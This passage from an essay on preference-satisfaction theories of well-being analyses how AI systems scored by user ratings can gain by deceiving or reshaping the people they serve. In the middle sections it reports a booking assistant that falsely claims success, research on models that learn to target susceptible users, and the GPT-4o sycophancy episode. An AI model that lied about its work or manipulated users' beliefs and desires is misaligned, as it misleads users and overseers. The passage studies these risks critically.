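It is also unclear how many of these changes are changes in preference. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparable stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a participant's background and values, 59.2% reconsidered, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Fitting its tone to their personality had no reliable effect, and neither kind of personalization made people rate the AI more highly. But the participants presumably wanted a good investment both before and after the discussion, and the AI changed their view of how to get one.

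*Constructive Alignment* distinguishes short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These categories help sort the results. A click is mostly evidence of a short-term want, while the stock rankings concern means to an end. The moral ratings come closer to values, but a person can come to think nepotism is less wrong without wanting more of it. The questionnaire about personal success measures values most directly, and the effect on those answers disappeared fastest.

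### A month of conversation

A more direct method is to ask people whom they want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 944 people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred even among people who had originally asked for the kind of partner they didn't get.

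An answer given minutes after a chat may not last, so the team also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about topics that were personal, non-personal or up to them. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
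|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Up to the participant | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group showed no shift, which suggests that daily use alone isn't enough to cause one. The trial's weaknesses include that the analysis covered only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and that nobody checked whom participants actually turned to afterwards.

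The result may also reflect learning. In the five-minute experiments, people found the AI much more supportive than they had expected. If someone has always wanted a sympathetic listener and discovers that a chatbot is one, their choice changes but the desire behind it does not. A defender of informed preferences might even consider the new choice an improvement because it is better informed.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a change in what people wanted for which learning is a less natural explanation. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", for instance more inclined to joke, express emotion and talk about itself. In the first session, people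 rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions wanted future AI companionship 5.83 points more than the others did.

People's wish for AI companionship grew while their pleasure in the conversations faded. If they had just learned that they enjoyed the product, both should have risen. This is probably the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change what people want, as opposed to what they believe will satisfy them, though the effect was modest, at under six points. Among 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, Kirk and colleagues detected no effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later. Letting the AI remember earlier chats mostly made no difference,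 and a month with a relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

### Field studies

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. Field studies reduce this problem but usually make it harder to identify causes or preferences.

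*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment in healthcare, gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, which 17% of them used. Access changed what patients knew and what they asked their physicians for. Physicians did not start treating their other patients differently, and any change in their practice ended with the experiment. Patients with access were less satisfied overall and less inclined to follow medical advice, so the chatbot influenced people without making them easier to please. As with the stocks, a patient who requests a different treatment after reading about it may still want the same thing, to get well.

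*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the study was observational, and people who are already withdrawing from others may turn to AI companions. Not everyone became attached, and 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether by the second survey.

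*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews work in which recommendations led individuals to explore more widely while total demand concentrated on fewer items. Other studies in the review found that news recommendations can increase polarization, depending on the user and the design. It is hard to tell from consumption data like these whether people's tastes changed or only the options they were shown. If a streaming service stops showing someone westerns, that person will watch fewer of them, even if they like westerns as much as before.

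### Whether the gain selected the system

YouTube and Meta have reported better performance from recommenders trained for long-term results. The improvement may have come from better predictions of what people already liked, so it does not show that changing people's preferences improved performance.

There is more evidence about chatbots, though it is indirect. Kirk and colleagues measured 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest this is because developers usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. These ratings can also reward flattery. In the 28-day trial, the more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings, the more likely that participant was to choose an AI afterwards, though Shi and colleagues did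 not vary this behaviour experimentally.

A rating of one conversation doesn't measure what the user will want next month. If such ratings made chatbots more relationship-seeking, it was because people liked the conversations at the time, and the later wish for AI companionship was a side effect. For a company to select chatbots because they strengthen that wish, it would have to score them on the results, such as how many users still return after several weeks. A company that chooses between models by such a score could favour the ones that make people want more AI companionship, even if nobody there intends it. To find out whether this has happened, researchers would need a company's records of which versions it kept and why, along with measurements of how each version changed its users.

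## Getting what one wants and feeling that one has it

Clicks, ratings and return visits record how people react to what they believe they received, which can be better or worse than what they actually received.

Suppose a man wants above all for his wife to be faithful and for the vaccine he spent thirty years developing to protect children. His wife has had a lover for years, and the vaccine doesn't work, but his colleagues hide the results to spare him. He dies content, with his two strongest desires frustrated. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* describes the opposite case. A writer living under a repressive regime gives his manuscript to a friend, who smuggles it abroad and publishes it to great acclaim, but the news never reaches him, so he gets what he wanted most without knowing it. Parfit's case of the stranger whose recovery he never hears about is similar, except that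 the writer's desire concerns his own life.

### Satisfaction that nobody feels

The plain desire-satisfaction theory implies that the author's life went well in the way he cared about most, and that the husband's went badly. Many people find this right, because the husband wanted a faithful wife and not just the belief that he had one.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a version that counts only desires about one's own life. He imagines an exile who can never again hear from their children. If an avalanche kills one of the children, this version does not count the death as making the exile's life go worse. But if the children's lives go badly because of how the exile raised them, the exile's life does go worse on this version, because the exile wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't. Parfit thinks this holds even if the children's troubles begin only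 after the exile has died. The exile's not knowing about the troubles makes no difference, so it can hardly matter if death is the reason the exile doesn't know.

If unfelt satisfaction counts, though, the theory seems to imply that someone could be miserable every day and still have a perfect life. Imagine a person whose desires are all satisfied and who has excellent but misleading evidence that they are all frustrated. Heathwood (2006) argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that nobody can be miserable without having frustrated desires. To be bored, for example, is to want to be doing something else. So the miserable person can't have everything they want.

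Most people probably also want to know whether they have got what they wanted. Suppose the author wants to be published with strength 10 and wants to hear about it with strength 8. If he is published but never hears about it, his net gain is 10 − 8 = 2. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* objects to this kind of answer because, intuitively, people in such cases gain nothing, rather than a little. But people's intuitions are probably not precise enough to distinguish a gain of 2 from a gain of 0.

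### The experience requirement

Philosophers who think that a satisfied desire does a person no good unless they feel its satisfaction accept some form of the experience requirement. Under the weaker form, a satisfied desire counts only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. Under the stronger form, two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the people who live them.

James Griffin gave a simple case against the requirement. If someone cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected, you are worse off even if you never find out. A defender can reply that you would have spent the money, so your later experiences would have been different. This reply doesn't work for the husband. If the deception is perfect, his life would have felt the same with a faithful wife, so the stronger requirement implies that the affair did not make him worse off.

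Robert Nozick's experience machine raises the same problem on a larger scale. It would give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and most people say they would not plug in. Hawkins (2016) notes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many philosophers think the example refutes every theory based only on mental states, but considers its implications more complex.

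*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a weaker requirement that avoids this problem. Under this requirement, a satisfied desire benefits a person only while they have the desire, what they want is true, and they are aware of both. Nobody can be aware of something false, so the husband gains nothing from falsely believing that his wife is faithful. The author gains nothing either, unless the news reaches him. One argument for this view is that anyone who rejects it should happily accept a dollar to forget that all their desires are satisfied.

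But the author wrote his book for people to read, not so that he could hear about it. If he had to choose between real readers he would never know of and false news of readers, he would presumably choose the real readers. A defender of the awareness requirement can answer that neither option benefits him, and that he chooses the readers because he cares about more than his own well-being. That is coherent, but it means some of the things people want most contribute nothing to how well their lives go.

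### Belief without satisfaction

Heathwood's 2006 theory goes further and does not require that desires actually be satisfied. On this view, well-being consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. The sum is calculated as in the plain theory, except that the person's beliefs determine whether a desire counts as satisfied. The husband's desires about his marriage and his vaccine therefore both count as fully satisfied.

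Heathwood also thinks that taking pleasure in something's being so is wanting it for its own sake while believing that it is so. If so, the theory is a form of hedonism, which Heathwood welcomes. One difficulty is that people sometimes crave things they don't enjoy. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, notes that wanting and liking appear to be different systems in the brain. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, later proposed counting only desires in which a person is genuinely attracted to something, not merely disposed to try to get it.

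A more serious objection is that false beliefs are often easier to produce than results. If belief is what benefits people, then anyone who could deceive themselves more easily than get what they want would be foolish not to. Heathwood replies that a deceived life can be high in well-being but low in dignity or achievement, which is why we don't envy it. That may well explain our reaction to the husband. But an agent that maximizes only well-being gives no weight to dignity or achievement, so it would still be free to deceive people.

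For readers who remain unconvinced, Heathwood offers a version in which true beliefs count for more than false ones. This reduces the incentive to deceive but doesn't remove it. If a true belief is worth twice as much as a false one, an agent with a limited budget should still deceive people whenever doing so costs less than half as much as giving them what they want.

L. W. Sumner kept happiness at the centre of well-being but required it to be informed and autonomous. The husband is happy only because he doesn't know about the affair, so his happiness doesn't show that his life is going well. It is hard to say how much a person has to know, since nobody knows every fact about their own marriage. Sumner answered that a fact matters only if learning it would change how the person feels about their life. An affair would then do no harm to a man who wouldn't mind it. But an agent could exploit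 this by getting the husband to stop caring about fidelity before he finds out. Only the autonomy condition can rule that out, and it concerns how people come to have their attitudes rather than whether they get what they want.

### An agent that sees only ratings

Designers who score an agent by people's ratings reward it for what people believe, whichever theory of well-being the designers accept. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking fails. It can spend an hour trying to repair the booking, which works 70% of the time. The traveller rates a late booking 7 out of 10 and an admitted failure 3, so on average repair earns

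0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8.

The assistant can also announce that the flight is booked. A traveller who believes this gives it a 9, but 20% of travellers check before they rate, and they give it a 1. Hiding the failure therefore earns

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4.

Even a repair that always worked would earn only 7. If a share d of travellers discover the truth before rating, hiding earns 9 − 8d, so repair is better only when d is above 0.4. Asking for ratings after the date of travel would solve the problem here, because everyone finds out at the airport. That wouldn't help in a case like the husband's, where the truth never comes out.

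The traveller wants the flight throughout. The assistant gains by deceiving them even though it doesn't change what they want.

### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general result of this kind. They study training in which a person compares two records of a system's behaviour and picks the better one, but sees only part of what happened. Let s be what actually happened, O(s) the part that the evaluator sees, and G(s) the true value of s to the evaluator. From O(s), the evaluator guesses what happened, giving each possibility s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). Training then rewards the apparent value

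G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all possibilities s′.

For any policy, let J be its average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what happened, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. It follows that

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy that looks best but isn't has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that is best but doesn't look it, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to look less bad. A doctoral student overjustifies, for instance, by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator and that the evaluator's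 preferences never change.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. By default the log reports only errors, so a silent log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried. When a simulated evaluator believed with 90% probability that silence meant success, the trained assistant skipped the installation. When the probability was 10%, the assistant installed the software but produced a long log that the evaluator would have preferred not to read.

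One remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary training had chosen the wrong action. It led to the best action in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. Even with this remedy, sometimes no amount of feedback can reveal how much the evaluator values outcomes that look the same to them. The remedy also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which was easy in these tests because the evaluator was a formula.

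### Models trained to please their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and used other models to play its users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on both.

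In some conversations, users asked for help with bookings. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In others, users described temptations such as gambling, drinking or theft and gave high ratings to replies that supported these temptations, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The team found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

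Real users would not all reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which only some did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. At first the model could tell users apart by descriptions of their characters, some of which said they were easily led. In a later test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was a liking for red or blue, and the model learned to use that too. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to distinguish them during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

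This targeting makes the behaviour hard to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, presumably because the tests contained none of the clues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it.

The experiments don't show how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and no real booking tool fails every time. Williams and colleagues argue that the targeting result makes realism less important, since a few susceptible users are enough. They also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, who found with real evaluators that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right.

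### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update because of the users' positive reaction.

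So user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release the model. Companies rarely explain in such detail why they chose one version over another. OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an earlier company statement attributing the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode also isn't evidence that the model changed what people wanted, since they may have enjoyed flattery all along.

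### Scoring what actually happened

Designers could check the facts instead of relying on ratings. Suppose the booking assistant scores 1 if the traveller ends up with what they want and −1 otherwise. Hiding the failure now scores −1, and attempting a repair scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

But the assistant might also talk the traveller into staying at home. Say this works 80% of the time, and that travellers rate the assistant 6 if they are persuaded and 3 if they aren't. The persuaded travellers want to be at home, and they are, so persuasion scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A third way of scoring compares the outcome with the traveller's original request:

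| After the booking fails | Average rating | Has what they want at the end | Has what they first asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to repair it | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hide the failure | 7.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Talk them out of the trip | 5.4 | 0.6 | −1 |

Checking the facts removes the reward for deception, but in this example it makes changing the traveller's mind the best option.

Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues tried to stop their booking model from lying by filtering out training conversations that another model judged harmful. The booking model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. It was still rewarded based on ratings and couldn't repair the booking, so the experiment didn't test outcome scoring itself. Williams and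 colleagues also distinguish exploiting people's feedback from changing their preferences in a deep and lasting way, and doubt about one trip isn't a deep change. Still, the result suggests that when designers block deception, training can push a model towards influencing what users want.

Scoring an agent by the original request removes the reward for persuasion, but it also locks in that request, even if the traveller no longer wants to go because their child is ill. Many desires are also harder to check than a flight booking, which the airline has on record. Nobody keeps a record of whether a friendship is close or a career worthwhile, so an agent that serves these desires will probably depend on what people report.

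Satisfying people's preferences by changing them would be a problem even if they knew all the facts. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* (2020), Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. You could never return to your old life, but a "complacency pill" would gradually make you want the new one and stop missing the old. Far more of your desires would be satisfied than if you refused. You would know they were satisfied, and nobody would have deceived you. Heathwood suspects that very few people who are attached to their lives would even consider the offer.

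## Giving an existing person new desires and then satisfying them

The complacency pill makes people stop wanting their old lives. Someone could also leave a person's existing desires unchanged and add new ones that are certain to be satisfied.

Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. The desire becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour, but you have a lifetime supply of the drug, so this never happens. You spend the rest of each day as you would have anyway. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you always regret it, but the regret is weaker than the morning desire. If the desire has strength 9 and the regret has strength 4, each day adds 9 − 4 = 5 to your total desire satisfaction, or 1,825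 over a year. If a life is measured by the sum of its satisfied desires, the drug therefore makes your life better, which Parfit finds implausible.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige gives an example without addiction. Someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Fehige doubts that this does Kate a favour. This doubt may arise partly because the tree has nothing to do with Kate's life. Its being red would seem to do little for her even if she had wanted it since childhood. The case of the addictive drug is a better test, because a desire for an injection is about one's own life.

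### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit rejects the obvious repair of ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have, because it implies that great pain isn't bad for the person in pain. On his account, to be in pain is to want strongly not to be in the state you are in. People in pain would prefer not to have that desire, so the repair would ignore it.

He turns instead to what he calls global theories, which count only preferences about the whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole, rather than adding up all of a person's desires. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction, so a global theory implies that the drug makes your life worse. The morning desires don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed the global preference.

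Global preferences also seem to help Parfit with a choice between fifty superb years and an immensely long life that contains a few small pleasures each day. If the long life is long enough, its sum is higher, but Parfit would prefer the fifty years. Heathwood replies by imagining a series of lives, each twice as long as the previous one and about 95% as good per year. Each life seems better than the one before it, and Parfit would presumably prefer it. But after ninety steps, a year is worth only about 1% of a year in the first life. Someone who prefers each life to the one before it but also prefers the first life to the final one has inconsistent preferences, so appealing to global preferences doesn't settle the choice.

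Heathwood has doubts about the drug example too. If you strongly want an injection, know you are getting it and still want it as it happens, it is hard to see how you could fail to enjoy it. If you do enjoy it and it does no harm, the drug resembles morning coffee, which a friend might have taught you to love. Your regret would be like the guilt that people with a strict religious upbringing can feel about innocent pleasures. Heathwood also finds the term "global" unclear. Each injection is a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so the morning desires may count as global.

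Even if the term were clear, someone could change global preferences too. Parfit assumes that you go on regretting the addiction, but suppose the drug also made you glad to be an addict. Parfit counts the preferences a person would have in each alternative, so the addicted life would now satisfy a global preference. If that preference were strong enough, a global theory would favour the injection. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a similar point with an example adapted from Arneson, who imagines a pill that would replace his love of his spouse, philosophy and mountain biking. In the adapted version, the pill would leave him wanting only to read about science. However strongly he objects beforehand, we can stipulate that his later satisfaction is greater.

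### Proactive and reactive views

In 1989 Brian Barry argued that critics such as Rawls had misread the desire theory. Rawls assumed that a desire theorist wants people to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry found it more plausible that the good consists in satisfying the wants people actually have. Such a theorist favours making desires satisfied but is neutral about making satisfied desires, a slogan Barry modelled on Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

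On the proactive view, gaining a new satisfied desire in itself benefits a person. On the reactive view it does not, and the way to benefit people is to satisfy the desires they already have.

The proactive view fits many ordinary judgments about what benefits people. If you introduce a friend to climbing and they come to love it, you seem to have done them good, and a person who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. A reactive theorist can answer that the friend already wanted to enjoy themselves, and climbing satisfied that desire. But this answer doesn't work for a newborn, who has no desires about the decades ahead. If only existing desires matter, it is hard to explain what a baby loses by dying. Symmetry also favours the proactive view. Giving someone a desire that can never be satisfied seems to harm them, so it would be odd if giving them one that will be satisfied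 didn't benefit them.

The best argument for the reactive view is that what is good for a person must suit that person. Connie Rosati points out that hypnosis, brain surgery or indoctrination could make a woman care about all sorts of things. She might then get them, but someone would have changed her to suit those things instead of finding things that suit her. The same objection applies to getting Ann to want the banana she already has. The reactive view also preserves much of what attracted people to a desire theory, since it starts with what a person cares about. The proactive view treats satisfaction as good for people even if they don't want more of it.

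### Two tests for a reactive view

Suppose a hypnotist can make a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic in which she has no interest. The new desire would have strength 5. The ordinary sum gives these scores:

| | She gets the book | She doesn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Not hypnotized | 0 | 0 |
| Hypnotized | +5 | −5 |

A reactive theorist denies that the hypnotist benefits her by implanting the desire and then buying her the book. But two other judgements are hard to reject, even for someone who finds the reactive view attractive:

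- Once she wants the book, getting it benefits her, however she came to want it.
- If a bystander can't affect the hypnosis but knows it is coming, and orders the book today so that it arrives when she wants it, the bystander benefits her.

Both judgements depend on +5 being better than −5. The difficulty is to accept them without also accepting that +5 is better than 0. Fehige manages this by counting only frustration, but theorists who think that satisfied desires do people some good need another way. Four proposals restrict which desires count:

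| Desires that count | Does the book help her once she wants it? | Does the bystander help her? | Does implanting the desire help her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an acceptable origin | No | No | No |
| Those she actually has, now or later | Yes | Yes | No |
| Those she has at present | Yes | No | No, when the hypnotist acts |
| Those that don't depend on what the person judging does now | Yes | Yes | No for the hypnotist beforehand, yes for the bystander |

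**Acceptable origins.** The hypnotized woman may want the book as much as a reader who discovered it in a library, and it is hard to believe the gift is worthless to her. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, considers a viewer who wants a vacuum-powered haircutting device because of a late-night infomercial. Often such a viewer loses interest once the device arrives, or can't afford it, and a desire theorist can explain why buying it was a mistake. But if the viewer is glad to have it and remains so, Heathwood thinks it does the viewer good. Excluding desires produced by hypnosis and infomercials also leaves the proactive view in place for every other desire, so an agent could still raise someone's total by honestly introducing them to one cheap hobby after another.

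**Actual desires.** Suppose the hypnotist implants the desire and buys the book. This satisfies a desire the woman actually has, so it scores +5. If the hypnotist had bought her the book without hypnotizing her, that would also score +5 when judged by the desire she actually has, so implanting the desire added nothing. A reactive theorist wants this verdict, but it implies that the book would have done her good even if she had never wanted it. Eden Lin notes that, by this method, someone could count as well off in a world where all the desires they had there were frustrated. The method also does little to restrain the hypnotist, who knows beforehand that the woman will benefit if the plan goes ahead and won't if it doesn't.

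Parfit shows that this method can also lead to contradictions. Suppose he stays home to read *King Lear* and is glad he did. By his actual preferences, going to a party would have been worse. But if he had gone to the party, he would have been glad of that, and by those preferences staying home would have been worse. Parfit therefore judges each evening by the preferences he would have during it. If he would be very glad to have read the play and only mildly glad to have gone out, reading gives him the better evening. This seems sensible, but judging each outcome by the preferences held in it also scores the hypnotized woman with her book at +5 and the woman left alone at 0.

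If only present desires count, the hypnotist's plan does the woman no good at the time, and the book begins to matter once she wants it. But the bystander has to order the book before then, when ordering it has no value. Saving for an old age that you don't yet care about would be equally pointless. How well a life goes would also depend on when someone asks, even if everyone agreed on what happens in it.

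**Desires that don't depend on the chooser.** The hypnotist and the bystander may know the same facts and act on the same day, but only the hypnotist decides whether the desire will exist. This suggests that benefit depends on who is judging. On this proposal, a satisfied desire counts as a benefit from a person's standpoint at a given time only if its existence doesn't depend on what that person does then. The bystander can count satisfying the desire as a benefit from the start, while the hypnotist can do so only after implanting it.

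This proposal passes both tests, but it has strange consequences. From the bystander's standpoint, the hypnotist does the woman good by implanting a desire that will be satisfied, and afterwards the hypnotist can also see it as a kindness. If the woman has no control over whether she is hypnotized, the desire also counts from her own standpoint, so she should welcome the hypnosis even though the hypnotist must deny that it benefits her. Defenders of the reactive view wanted to respect her standpoint, and this proposal seems to do that poorly.

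Asking what the hypnotized woman would want if she were fully informed doesn't obviously help either, since she may want the book just as much after learning all about it.

### Is the good thing the satisfaction or the object?

The philosophers Rabinowicz and Österberg debated two readings of preference utilitarianism, which differ over what is good when Ronnie wants to dance and does. Rabinowicz defended the object reading, on which the dancing is good because Ronnie wants to dance. Österberg defended the satisfaction reading, on which the good thing is the combination of his wanting to dance and his dancing.

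Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, argues for the object reading. Ronnie cares about dancing, but he might not also want to be someone whose desires are satisfied. On the satisfaction reading, the combination of his desire and its object is good for him even if he doesn't want that combination, so the desire theory becomes an objective-list theory with one item.

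The distinction matters for new desires because an agent can create a combination by supplying either the desire or its object. If the woman already owns *The Song of Roland*, a hypnotist who makes her want it creates a new combination. On the object reading, the hypnotist hasn't produced anything good, because the woman already had the book. The hypnosis has only made owning it good for her.

This captures much of what seems wrong with fitting desires to the world, but doesn't by itself remove the incentive to do so. Van Weelden grants that the two readings may agree about how well off each person is. If they do, an agent that maximizes total well-being has the same best plan under both. To avoid this, Rabinowicz let people's actual desires determine what is valuable, even in situations where they would want different things. But this again implies that a book can benefit someone who doesn't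 want it.

The object reading also has trouble with desires that people lose. Suppose a man wants humans to colonize Mars but loses interest before they do. The colony still seems to count as good for him, because he wanted it. Heathwood's 2005 theory avoids this result by requiring that people still want a thing when they get it.

### Reasons instead of welfare

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), Dale Dorsey uses the object reading to give a different kind of answer. He considers whether preference theorists must be neutral between people getting what they want and changing their preferences to fit what they have. In his example, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has only one set of tests left. She could instead take a pill that would make her want, just as strongly, to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either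 way, but argues that she ought, for her own sake, to become an astronaut. On his view, people have self-interested reasons to pursue only what is good for them independently of the choice they are making. Being an astronaut is already good for Faith because she wants it, whereas being a pilot would become good for her only if she took the pill, so that good can't be a reason to take the pill.

When applied to other people, the principle gives the hypnotist no reason to implant the desire, but it does give a reason to buy the book once the woman wants it. The bystander has a reason to order the book in advance. Reasons belong to particular people at particular times, so these differences don't imply that the woman's welfare depends on who is assessing it.

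The drawback of Dorsey's principle is that people can have reason, for their own sake, to do what leaves them worse off. Dorsey accepts this in the case of an athlete who could either pursue Olympic ambitions with mixed success or take a pill and want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks settling for shuffleboard would be a tragedy, even if it gave the athlete higher welfare. But people who find it tragic probably also doubt that the athlete would be better off, so the example may count against the way Dorsey measures welfare. Preference utilitarians would also find Dorsey's principle as hard to justify as Zinke's rule of satisfying actual preferences first.

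The principle also seems to forbid some sensible changes of desire. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) describes a man who badly wants to be taller. Nothing can satisfy this desire, so he seems to have a good reason to try to become content with his height.

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, supposes that Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about it a little longer. The choice has the same structure as before, so Dorsey's principle implies that she should stop thinking and become an astronaut. Heathwood concludes that changing one's desires to fit the world is just as reasonable as changing the world to fit them. An objector may be right that thinking differs from taking a pill, even if Faith learns no new facts by it, but this objection concerns how her desire changes, which Dorsey's principle does not mention.

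In another of Heathwood's examples, Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay for life. Either of two drugs would cure him, but Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the weather, or about whether he will like it later. Drug C is clearly the better choice, but he will want cold weather only if he takes it, so under the principle, satisfying that desire doesn't count in the drug's favour.

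A reactive theorist could reply that Drug W harms Steven by giving him a desire that Fargo will frustrate, while Drug C does him no such harm. This gives the right answer, but only if new frustrated desires count against an act and new satisfied desires don't count in favour of it. The theorist still has to explain why the two should count differently.

### Desires the examples leave out

Yu explains the reluctance to take Faith's pill without changing the desire theory. Readers probably assume that Faith also wants to keep the desires that make her who she is, to avoid altering her mind artificially and to lead a meaningful life. Suppose she has just one of these hidden desires, with strength 3, and that her desire to be an astronaut has strength 5. The pill would replace the second desire with an equally strong one to be a pilot, but it might also make her want to have changed:

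| Strength of the added desire to have changed | Becomes an astronaut | Takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

Yu accepts that when the added desire has strength 6, self-interest gives Faith no reason to prefer either option, though self-respect might. Yu compares Faith with a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily come to want vanilla and get that. If the child has no hidden desires about the matter, being neutral between the flavors seems right.

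This is a plausible account of why people dislike the pill. But hidden desires can be outweighed, just as higher-order preferences can. If the added desire had strength 7, taking the pill would be better for Faith on this account. A similar problem arises for considerations outside welfare, such as respect for Faith's autonomy, if large enough gains in welfare can outweigh them.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that newly created desires should never outweigh the loss to existing ones just by being strong or numerous enough. Counting only existing desires would give the bystander no reason to order the book, and counting only desires that will exist whatever the agent chooses raises the problems of benefit that varies with who is judging. The essay also rejects giving existing desires extra weight, because a large enough gain would still justify replacing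 them. Its stricter view also affects whether to create people. If newly created satisfied desires are no gain in themselves, there is no reason to create a happy person for that person's own sake, since someone who doesn't yet exist has no desires.

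## Creating new beings who are easy to satisfy

An agent that maximizes satisfied preferences can create new beings whose desires are easy to satisfy, instead of changing what existing people want. These beings have no old ambitions to lose and never objected to a change, so two of the usual complaints about the complacency pill and the addictive drug don't apply.

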